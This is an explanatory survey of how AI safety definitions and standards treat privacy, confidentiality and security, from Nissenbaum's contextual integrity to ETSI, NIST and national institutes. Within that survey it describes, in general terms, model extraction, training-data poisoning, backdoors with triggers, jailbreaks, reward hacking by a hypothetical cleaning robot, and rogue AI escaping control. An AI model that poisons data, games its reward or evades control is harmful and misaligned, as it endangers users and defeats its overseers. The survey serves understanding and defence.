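# Privacy, confidentiality and security as parts of AI safety, from data collection to retirement

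## Safety, security, privacy and confidentiality across an AI system's life

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who work on it disagree about which harms count. Some count death, injury and property damage, some count mainly catastrophes, and others include harm to people's rights, such as the exposure or misuse of personal information. Security, confidentiality and privacy have older literatures in computer science, law and philosophy. The dispute over whether AI safety should include them is partly about what the term means and partly about where effort should go.

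A failure to protect information can cause harm directly or enable others to cause it. When a hospital leaks a patient's record, the leak is a direct harm to her, whatever anyone does with the record next. If a thief steals the files of a powerful AI model, nobody may have been harmed yet, but the company's loss is an enabling failure because the thief can use the model to attack others. Privacy can also conflict with other safety aims, as when a company reads its users' conversations to find people who are planning violence.

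Training a model means showing it examples and adjusting its internal numbers until it makes fewer errors. These numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to reach a goal. A prompt is the input a user gives a model, while a system prompt contains standing instructions from the company running the system. Logs are the company's records of what users and the system did.

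### What security protects

Security is the protection of a system and its data against deliberate attack. Specialists commonly divide it into confidentiality (only authorised people can see the information), integrity (nobody can alter it without authority) and availability (authorised people can use it when they need it). *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, includes all three when it defines data security as protecting data from unauthorised discovery, access and use, from modification, and from destruction.

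An attacker can breach the confidentiality of a company's model without breaking into any system, by sending the model a large number of queries and studying the answers to build a close copy. The *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), calls this model extraction and warns that it can expose trade secrets.

Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which someone plants material in the training data to make the finished model misbehave. To change how ordinary software behaves, an intruder has to change the program. But a machine-learning model takes its decision logic from data, as the NSA points out, so an attacker can change that logic by manipulating the data.

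An attack on availability can harm people even if no information leaks and no records are altered. For example, if an attacker floods a hospital's appointment-booking chatbot with requests until patients cannot get through, a patient may miss her treatment.

Any of these attacks can cause anything from a commercial nuisance to bodily harm, depending on what the system does. A poisoned film recommender may make poor suggestions, but a poisoned model that advises patients could injure someone. ETSI's guide defines harm as bodily injury, damage to property or the environment, or interference with a person's fundamental rights. Writers often reserve "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, but *Operationalising AI Safety* (Dash, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent push to treat the two together because their boundaries overlap.

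### Why confidentiality is not privacy

Confidentiality means keeping information from anyone not authorized to see it, whether or not it concerns a person. If a rival extracts a manufacturer's model for predicting when machine parts will wear out, the manufacturer loses a trade secret. This breaches confidentiality but not privacy, because the model contains no information about people.

The reverse case is lawful profiling. A data broker, a company that compiles and sells information about people, gathers public records and shopping histories and infers from them that a man is ill or in debt. Where the law permits this, it involves no break-in or leaked secret. The usual defence is that people have no privacy claim over facts that any passer-by could have seen.

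Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, has argued against that defence for two decades. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest says that he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who hears both remarks can infer that the guest is a murderer, though neither remark reveals this alone. Machine learning makes the same kind of inference from far more data, and a rule that protects only the separate facts does not protect the conclusion drawn from them.

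### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's alternative is a theory called contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) first applied it to public surveillance, where established theories of privacy gave unsatisfying answers. The theory starts from the idea that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, not secrecy. Tenants who show landlords their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings don't give up any privacy.

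A flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the part of social life where it happens, such as health care, education or work. To state such a norm, Nissenbaum specifies five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, "in confidence", "required by law" or "for sale". She insists on all five, and cites two large survey experiments in which people interpreted descriptions with a missing element differently.

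For example, a warehouse worker might tell her doctor that she has had a seizure. She is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information is a symptom, and she tells him in confidence. If the doctor passes it to a neurologist who will treat her, the sender and recipient change but the flow still fits the norms of medicine. If he tells her employer without asking her, the subject and the information are still the same, but the recipient now has power over her wages and the condition of confidence is gone, so the flow breaks the norm under which she spoke.

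Nissenbaum holds that when a new flow of information breaks a norm, there is a presumption against it, which further argument can overturn. That argument first weighs the interests of those involved. The worker may lose her job, while an employer wants healthy staff, and these interests alone could support either side. Nissenbaum then considers ethical and political values, such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context, in this case medicine. If patients fear that their doctors will tell others, they may lie, move from doctor to doctor or stay away, which harms their own health and can harm other people's. This concern applies however reasonable the employer may be. But if a patient's disease is contagious, the purposes of medicine may support telling public health officials despite her objection.

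The case is harder if the worker drives a forklift, because her colleagues' physical safety is then at stake and privacy conflicts with safety in the narrow sense. Contextual integrity has no rule that settles this conflict, but it shows which terms of the information flow could change. For example, the doctor might certify, without naming her condition, that she should not drive for six months. This changes the type of information shared without disclosing the rest of her record. Nissenbaum makes the general point that five parameters give regulators and engineers five things to adjust, while a cruder approach offers only disclosure or silence.

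She also objects to the common idea of trading privacy for security or convenience, because it assumes that privacy means stopping information from moving. Her objection has some merit, but the patient whose infection is reported to the health authority may still feel a loss of privacy, even if the disclosure is called "appropriate".

Nissenbaum discusses several other weak points in the theory. It starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, which critics can say the powerful wrote for their own benefit. She concedes that this may be so and hopes that her further tests will expose it. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter, the use to which the recipient puts the information, and she is increasingly persuaded. Its absence is a serious gap for AI, because a hospital that trains a model on records it already holds may send nothing to a new recipient,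 so none of the five original parameters might change. Norms about types of information also don't cover raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare location coordinates, which have no evident meaning until someone analyses them. A working definition of privacy should therefore cover people's legitimate claims over how others collect, use and infer information about them, as well as how they pass it on.

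### The stages of a system's life

Information can enter an AI system in one form and leave it years later in another, so privacy and security depend on what people do at each stage of the system's life. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), standard 22989 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. These stages do not always happen in order, because some systems keep training while in use, which ISO/IEC calls continuous learning.

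Other bodies divide the lifecycle differently. *AI system lifecycle*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, has three stages: discover, operate and retire. The NSA uses six stages from NIST, the US standards institute. These include a separate stage for collecting and processing data but none for retirement, and secure deletion is listed as a task under operation. Dash and colleagues also give data collection its own stage and find that privacy violations often first appear there. The ISO/IEC headings have no such stage, so an auditor who follows them has to remember to ask about data collection.

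The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists security duties in detail. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. In *A world first* (2026), ETSI describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI lifecycle. The standard builds on British government guidance and arranges 13 principles in five phases.

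| ETSI phase and principles | ISO/IEC stage | Who mainly acts | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design: (1) awareness of threats, (2) design for security, (3) threat and risk evaluation, (4) human responsibility | Design and development | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Choice of data; the system's permissions |
| Secure development: (5) protecting assets, (6) infrastructure, (7) supply chain, (8) documentation, (9) testing | Design and development | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Training and test data, weights, system prompts |
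| Secure deployment: (10) communication with users and affected entities | Deployment | System operators, with developers | Users' prompts and personal data |
| Secure maintenance: (11) updates, (12) monitoring | Operation and monitoring | Developers, system operators | Logs, prompts, updated weights |
| Secure end of life: (13) disposal | Retirement | Developers and system operators, with data custodians | Stored data, weights, configuration |

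ETSI maps its phases to only four of the eight ISO/IEC stages. The other four have no matching phase, but the standard covers most of their content elsewhere. Its provisions on deciding whether to build a system correspond to inception, and its ninth principle, on testing, covers verification and validation. The standard places testing under development, but ETSI's guide adds that testing is also very important at deployment.

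ETSI's examples include a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and schedules appointments. If a software company builds the chatbot, the company is the developer and the hospital is the system operator. The hospital's records department may be a data custodian, ETSI's term for whoever controls data permissions and integrity. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

At the design stage, the company and the hospital must document the problem they want to solve and the security risks involved. They must give the chatbot only the permissions it needs on other systems, so a chatbot that books appointments should have access to the diary but not to pathology results. The data custodian must ensure that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the training data, which is similar to the "use" condition that Datta proposed.

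During development, the most valuable assets are the training data and the weights. ETSI requires the company to keep non-public training data inside dedicated training and development environments, and to give proportionate protection to weights that could be confidential. The company must also record where it obtained public data, because people tend to discover data poisoning only after training, if at all. ETSI requires security testing before release, but only recommends ("should" rather than "shall") checking whether users can work out the training data from the model's answers, which seems lax for a model trained on patients' records.

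Once the chatbot is running, the hospital must tell patients who type in their symptoms how it will use and store what they write, and whether that text will be used for retraining or seen by employees. The former patient whose record helped train the model has less protection, because the duty to inform covers only users and she may never be one. At best, she is one of what ETSI calls "affected entities", whom the hospital and the company should help after a cyber incident. ETSI reminds everyone in the supply chain that data protection law may also apply to them, but leaves the matter to that law. A company could therefore meet the security standard and still use her record in a way she had no reason to expect.

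While a health chatbot is in use, the hospital must log what users and the system do so that it can investigate incidents. These logs also record what patients worry about, so the hospital has to guard them accordingly. The chatbot's answers need protection too. NSA advises organisations to give an AI system's output, in general, the same classification as its input, which would make a summary of a medical record as sensitive as the record. ETSI recommends that the company test each major update as though it were a new model. When the system is retired, the ETSI standard requires secure disposal of its data, weights and configuration files.

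## How AI safety has been defined

A hospital could follow ETSI's standard to the letter and still not know whether a leak from its chatbot would be a failure of AI safety. That depends on what it takes the term to mean. The definitions in use fall into four rough groups:

- The Physical conception: safety means avoiding death, injury and damage to property or the environment.
- The Accident conception: AI safety means preventing unintended harmful behaviour by AI systems.
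- The Catastrophic conception: AI safety is mainly or only about very large harms, especially from advanced systems.
- The Broad conception: AI safety covers harms from AI in general, including harms to privacy.

Several authors fit more than one group, and some belong to a group because of what they emphasise, whatever their formal definition.

### Physical harm and the engineering tradition

"Safety" had a settled meaning in engineering long before AI researchers began using the word. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or damage to the environment. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who draft standards, defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The guide limits harm to injury or damage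 to people's health and damage to property or the environment, so the two definitions cover mostly the same harms.

If a hospital's chatbot shows one patient's record to another, these definitions count it as a privacy failure but not a safety failure, unless the exposure damages the first patient's health. If an intruder deletes a drug allergy from a patient's record and a doctor then prescribes that drug, the security breach has injured the patient, and a safety engineer should have foreseen it. The Physical conception therefore covers privacy and security failures that enable an injury, but not exposure alone. ETSI's definition of harm is wider because it also includes interference with fundamental rights.

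In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He writes that system safety traditionally dealt with damage to people's physical health, followed by damage to property, and has more recently included psychological well-being and the environment. People who discuss AI safety now add discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions. Habli accepts these additions but wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", keeping the specialist methods that safety-critical industries use to help control physical and psychological harm. He does not explain which methods would control the harm caused by exposing a medical record.

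Habli separates safety from security by intent, treating unintended harm as an accident or incident and malicious harm as a security event. Under this distinction, a hospital has a safety incident if a programming mistake exposes a patient's record and a security event if a hacker exposes it, although the patient loses the same privacy either way.

The word "unacceptable" also matters in his definition. Engineers calculate risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity, but Habli says whether a risk is acceptable is a social question, which the people affected or their representatives should help to decide. For the hospital, that would mean asking patients what exposure they could accept. He adds that organisations deploying general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, often cannot access the model or its training data, so they cannot judge how likely a harm is.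 A hospital that buys such a model may be unable to find out whose records it was trained on.

### Accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined their subject by the cause of the harm. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and observed that public discussion often called preventing such accidents "AI safety". The researchers worked at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, and later authors have built on their list of problems or criticised it.

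Most of the problems arise from a system's objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. Amodei and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a "negative side effect"), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees any mess ("reward hacking"). It should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones, but nobody has time to check every object with it, so it has to learn from occasional answers ("scalable oversight"). While learning, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet; preventing such accidents is called "safe exploration". Habits that are harmless in an office might also be dangerous on a factory floor ("distributional shift").

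"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats privacy and security as related to its main subject, accidents in machine learning systems. In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy before turning to accidents, which they call another class of problem. Near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", they list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, with a question for each. The privacy question is how to protect it when applying machine learning to sensitive data such as medical records, and the security question is what a malicious adversary can do to a system. A footnote separates security from abuse: a criminal who fools a face-recognition system attacks its security, while a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website abuses AI. The heading suggests that they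 saw privacy and security as safety problems of some kind, though not as accidents. They also expected useful overlap between the topics.

Because this definition depends on cause, a privacy harm can still be an accident. Suppose the cleaning robot photographs every desk to look for rubbish and stores the pictures where all the staff can open them. If its designer never thought about the letters on those desks, the exposure is a negative side effect, like the broken vase. If the employer bought the robot to read the letters, the staff lose the same privacy, but this is not an accident because the robot is working as intended. The Accident conception therefore leaves out much commercial profiling, which also works as its designers intended.

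### Catastrophes

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined the safety of machine learning (ML) as research that makes ML's adoption more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare events with extreme consequences. This emphasis places the paper in the Catastrophic conception, although it also discusses dangers that do not threaten civilisation, such as self-driving cars that misread unusual stop signs and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

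One definition divides AI safety into four problems: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden faults), alignment (giving systems objectives that match human values) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the setting where people use the system). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this definition is broader than that of Amodei and colleagues because it adds monitoring and systemic effects.

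This wider scope includes security. Under robustness, the paper covers inputs that attackers craft to make a model err, such as malware altered to get past a detector. Under monitoring, it covers backdoors, hidden faults that make a model misbehave only when an attacker supplies a trigger. For example, a face-recognition system that controls a building's doors might admit anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant a backdoor by uploading a few poisoned images or code snippets to public websites and waiting for a developer to collect them as training data. Many products now derive from one original model, so poisoning that model can spread the backdoor to all of them.

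Cybersecurity is part of systemic safety for two reasons. Attackers could exploit ordinary software to take control of an autonomous system. Some models may also be "unsuitable for proliferation", so their owners will need to run them on secure computers, which makes the confidentiality of model weights a safety matter.

Hendrycks and colleagues strongly support work on privacy, fairness, ethics and policy, but they treat these as related areas and leave them out of their agenda "for purposes of scope". Like Amodei and colleagues, they refer readers to work on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals. They also mention companies that invade users' privacy, but only as an example of how the pursuit of profit can distort a company's goals. A company that followed this agenda would protect a dangerous model as part of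 its safety work but leave the confidentiality of patients' records to its privacy staff.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, organisational failures, and "rogue" AI systems that escape human control. The paper covers privacy through large-scale surveillance, which it places under malicious use. It counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction, because humanity could not recover from either.

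The paper describes how surveillance could begin as an attempt to make people safer. Fearing that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, a government might watch its citizens closely and restrict powerful AI to a trusted few. Earlier dictatorships needed millions of willing officials to watch and control a population. AI could collect and process the same information for a much smaller group, and because AI does not die as a dictator does, the regime would have fewer moments of weakness. A caption describes the result as "the complete erosion of freedom and privacy". In this account, the loss of privacy directly harms the whole population and keeps the rulers in power.

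Personal information plays a smaller part in the discussion of persuasion. A powerful group that controlled a chatbot could use what it learned about a user to make propaganda more convincing, if the chatbot had access to the user's email and files or had gained the user's trust as a companion.

The 2023 paper also treats theft and leaks of AI models as organisational risks and recommends state-of-the-art information security. In an invented example, a biotechnology company releases a model to approved researchers, and someone leaks it online within weeks. An extremist group that had failed for years to engineer a virus uses the leaked model to design one, and millions of people die. To reduce misuse, the paper recommends controlled access and checks on customers' identity, both of which require companies to learn more about their users. In the future it presents as ideal, monitoring stays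 at the minimum needed to make the risks negligible, and nobody can use it to suppress dissent.

One patient's exposed record does not reach the scale of any of these scenarios.

### Harms in general

Much of the support for the Broad conception comes from "socio-technical" researchers, who study an AI system together with the people and organisations around it. Roel Dobbe, who introduced AI researchers to methods from system-safety engineering in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines such a system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. Under this definition, a study of safety has to include managers, incentives and rules as well as the model.

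Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested three of the 2016 paper's problems against real cases. One case was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. US accident investigators gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. They also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators, whose behaviour managers could review but rarely did, and blamed this on an inadequate safety culture. Raji and Dobbe emphasise the safety culture, and conclude that a vocabulary based on the designer's intentions leaves out organisational failures of this sort.

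Raji and Dobbe discuss privacy as part of the problem of side effects. They argue that building a model can harm people before it makes any decisions, and they call this a harm of production. Developers of face recognition need millions of faces to train and test their systems, and international standards treat faces as sensitive biometric information. Raji and Dobbe therefore regard widespread privacy violation as part of the method of building these systems. Amodei and colleagues would have to exclude this case, since nothing in it goes against the developers' intentions.

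Raji and Dobbe also discuss the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations using its subscribers' data. Researchers showed how to de-anonymize the data, subscribers sued, and Netflix cancelled a further contest. US law protects records of what people watch unusually strongly, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without that protection.

A third case shows a drawback of protecting privacy. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM system to advise on cancer treatment. Health privacy laws prevented the system from using patients' records, so it based its advice on official guidelines and journal articles. The hospital's internal investigation found that the system fell short of medicine's "gold standard", and the programme ended before any physician trusted it with real patients. Raji and Dobbe,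 who do not blame the privacy laws, suggest that developers should treat substitute data with great care in such settings, or accept that machine learning does not suit some tasks.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson brought the socio-technical case to a wider audience with *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science*. They noted that the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and was planning a safety summit, but objected that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not resolve the critical questions. They argued that only a socio-technical approach could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped to organise in November 2023 between safety researchers and specialists in fairness, accountability,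 transparency and ethics.

A socio-technical approach to AI safety includes privacy only if an author also says that privacy harms count. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises safety research for focusing on better models, alignment and audits of unproven value, and recommends senior safety posts, rewards for employees who voice criticism, and honest reviews after near misses. These proposals concern how to make AI safe, and someone who cared only about physical injury could adopt all of them.

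Dash and colleagues, of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, list data privacy among the considerations that belong to safe AI development, and they want researchers to give equal weight to the whole range of risks. They trace AI safety as a formal discipline to discussions of superintelligence in the early 2000s. They also describe a later division of labour in the literature, in which AI ethics deals with present harms such as bias and invasion of privacy, and AI safety deals with unintended harms and the future reliability of systems. But a preface to their report, by staff of the German foundation that supported it, defines AI safety as making systems operate reliably, predictably and without unintended harm, which is close to the Accident conception.

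### What official bodies include

Governments have to choose among these meanings when they write laws and set up agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts two American texts. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treated limits on the use of data, independent audits and protection from discrimination as parts of safety. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt with "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A system that misused one patient's data could have breached the Blueprint's idea of safety while falling far below the bill's threshold.

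NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. It defines "safe" narrowly: a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. This is the Physical conception, and privacy and security are separate characteristics of equal standing. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict, because techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate when data are scarce.

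The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) uses "AI safety" as a broad term covering six elements: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. The "safety" element means avoiding damage to people's lives, bodies, property and minds and to the environment. The guide warns English readers that "safety" is only one element of "AI Safety". The Japanese text makes the distinction clearer by using an English loanword, *sēfuti*, for the whole and an ordinary Japanese word, *anzensei*, for the element. Apart from the label, the Japanese scheme looks much like NIST's, so a good part of the disagreement over whether privacy belongs to AI safety is about terminology.

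The Japan AI Safety Institute kept the six elements in version 1.20 of its *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), published on 7 July 2026. It revised the guide because of the spread of AI agents. Its staff collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents and added two subjects for evaluation, an agent's autonomous behaviour and its interaction with its surroundings. The guide links the second of these to safety, privacy, security and transparency. An evaluator therefore has to check that an agent does not send out information it should keep and, if it operates machinery, that it does not hurt anyone. The guide also adds questions about whether users have consented to an agent's use of their private information, and whether the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs.

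The guide lists security as an element of AI safety and defines it as preventing unauthorised manipulation from changing or stopping a system's behaviour. This definition covers integrity and availability. Confidentiality appears only in the guide's security evaluation, which also covers leaks of secret information.

The evaluations are also narrower than the definition. They cover systems built on large language models (the kind behind most chatbots), and mainly the direct effects on end users and on the databases, networks and services a system can reach. They exclude effects on other people and on society, although for agents the institute also considered some indirect effects. As under ETSI's standard, a former patient whose record helped train a chatbot does not count as a user, so she has to rely on the general requirement to protect privacy according to the importance of the data.

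Britain has moved towards a narrower remit. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes. He also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

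Kyle's letter does not mention privacy. Some of the crimes he lists, especially fraud, involve people's private information, so the institute may study privacy harms when it studies crime. In the letter, "security" means protecting the country and its citizens from serious threats, which is much broader than protecting a computer system and its data. The new name also does not limit the institute to deliberate attacks. Kyle cites a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

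The Japanese definition refers to "societal risks", which, according to a note, include physical, psychological and economic risks. The note cites the founding document of the UK's AI Safety Institute, as the body was then called.

In June 2025 the US government also removed "safety" from the name of its institute within NIST, renaming the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, the Commerce Department directed the center to focus on demonstrable risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and on possible backdoors in foreign AI systems. Privacy was not among the examples. The renaming did not alter NIST's separate framework, which includes "privacy-enhanced" as a characteristic. Dash and colleagues see a general shift in some countries from safety towards national security.

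The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, has narrowed as well. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This scope goes beyond the Accident conception because malicious use is deliberate. The 2025 edition had sections on privacy, jobs, market concentration, the environment and copyright under systemic risks. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and privacy no longer has its own section. Cyberattacks still have a section under malicious use.

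In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), socio-technical researchers at a Delft University of Technology laboratory had already criticised the 2025 edition of the report as too narrow. They objected to the dominance of technology-centred approaches, which they considered unable to deal with systemic risks.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary text that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most capable models and lists four systemic risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale privacy violation is not on the list, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights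 protects both private life and personal data, so a developer could have to assess a privacy risk, but only after identifying it as systemic. The code also separately requires developers to keep the models themselves secure.

| Body and text | Definition of safety, or remit | Place of privacy | Place of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | No danger to life, health, property or the environment | Separate characteristic of trustworthy AI | Separate characteristic, paired with resilience |
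| Japan AI Safety Institute, guide version 1.20 (2026) | Six elements, of which "safety" (life, body, property, mind, environment) is one | Element of AI safety | Element of AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute, letter from Kyle (2025) | Serious AI risks with security implications | Not mentioned | Main purpose, in the sense of national security and crime |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announcement (2025) | Demonstrable risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical threats | Not among the examples | Cybersecurity and foreign backdoors |
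| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | No section of its own, unlike in 2025 | Cyberattacks, under malicious use |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Four named systemic risks, plus others that developers identify | Possible further risk, through fundamental rights | Cyber offence as a named risk; separate duties to secure models |

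## Arguments for a wider and a narrower definition

NIST and the Japan AI Safety Institute list much the same concerns under different labels. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the choice of which concerns to call "AI safety" matters because it affects which research gets funded, whose work researchers read and which experts governments consult. They want a wide definition. Some computer scientists prefer to keep safety and security separate because they fear that people who merge them will neglect one or the other.

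### A definition based on harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as AI safety research if, and only if, it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They call this the Safety Conception, and it is a precise version of the Broad conception. It includes both work that stops a chatbot from revealing patients' records and work that stops it from helping someone build a bomb.

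They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but apply a narrower one in practice. Their evidence includes the emphasis on long-tail risks in the definition by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, and websites that introduce the field as a response to threats to civilisation. Under the narrower definition, privacy, bias and misinformation look marginal, even to people who say AI safety is about preventing harm.

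Two narrower definitions are alternatives to theirs. The Catastrophic conception, in their account, concerns future systems in particular. What they call the Engineering conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Unlike the Physical conception, which restricts harms, it restricts methods. Research counts only if it uses an engineer's tools, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

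Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the definitions by how well each would explain what recognised AI safety projects have in common and how well it would help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

In their view, the Catastrophic Conception explains the field badly because most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Research on how models withstand attacks applies to modest harms as much as to enormous ones. Harms of very different sizes can also share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception leaves out work that most people regard as central, such as theoretical arguments about whether an intelligent system would have reasons to seek power. They argue that a definition wider than their own would also fail, because it would include projects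 with no common aim.

To compare how well different definitions reduce harm, they imagine three research communities. The first funds projects and chooses advisers purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They expect the first to do best, since the others rule out some useful projects and experts in advance. They also warn of gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on whether a chatbot repeats private text from its training data, but only one adds that future models might leak weapon designs in the same way. A field devoted to catastrophe would have a reason to accept that team's paper and reject the other.

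The wide community does better in this comparison because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by the harm they would prevent. A real community with the same definition might rank them by fashion, or by what is easy to publish. The comparison also covers only the AI safety field, while the total harm depends on what everyone does. If privacy researchers already have their own journals, funders and regulators, their work would still get done under a narrow definition of AI safety. The paper's best answer is that leaders in AI safety have a growing influence on policymakers. A privacy specialist outside the field may therefore keep her grant but have no say in policy.

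The harm-based definition is also narrower than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions of power and legitimacy because these are not naturally questions about harm. They also leave out much of the work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed. They still think that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social harms should appear at the same conferences as research on catastrophes.

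### Protecting the world and protecting the system

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, expect definitions to remain disputed. They want everyone who manages AI risks to pursue two objectives, whatever names people use for them. Safety means preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has failed at safety. Someone who poisons a model's training data has caused a security failure, even if the model has not yet harmed anyone.

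These objectives require different ways of thinking about risk. An engineer who wants to prevent accidents can collect a large sample of failures, estimate how often each kind occurs and work to lower the average. Such estimates are much less useful against an attacker, who looks for the rare failure and triggers it on purpose. Qi and colleagues write that a fault triggered by accident one time in a million might occur every time if an attacker controls it.

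Suppose one question in a million makes a hospital's chatbot reveal another patient's record. If patients ask a thousand questions a day, the hospital can expect a leak roughly once every three years. But someone who discovers the right wording can get a record whenever they type it. The safety engineer minimises the expected loss over the inputs a system is likely to receive, while the security engineer minimises the largest loss an adversary can cause.

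The difference also explains a disagreement about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Critics of jailbreak research say that a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to use, so the jailbreak has done no real harm. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security point of view, somebody has broken a critical part of the system. Studying that failure now prepares developers for models whose answers would be dangerous.

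By breaking one component, attackers can also cause a system to misbehave and hurt people. Qi and colleagues therefore say that safety often requires security. But the two goals can conflict. Developers can train a model on deliberately misleading inputs so that it learns to resist them, but this tends to make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A medical model trained this way might resist a rare attack but misread more X-rays.

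Privacy has a small place in this scheme. The main text covers the confidentiality of training data, system prompts and users' conversations, and Qi and colleagues note that the company providing an AI service may itself be the adversary, since it can read the logs. They leave privacy itself to the last appendix, among "other relevant disciplines", where they describe it as a broad concept that protects autonomy and dignity, with risks that overlap with safety and security to varying degrees. A chatbot accidentally disclosing users' data, or an attacker extracting training data, is directly a safety or security risk. They consider working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data mainly a traditional privacy concern, although it can indirectly cause security problems.

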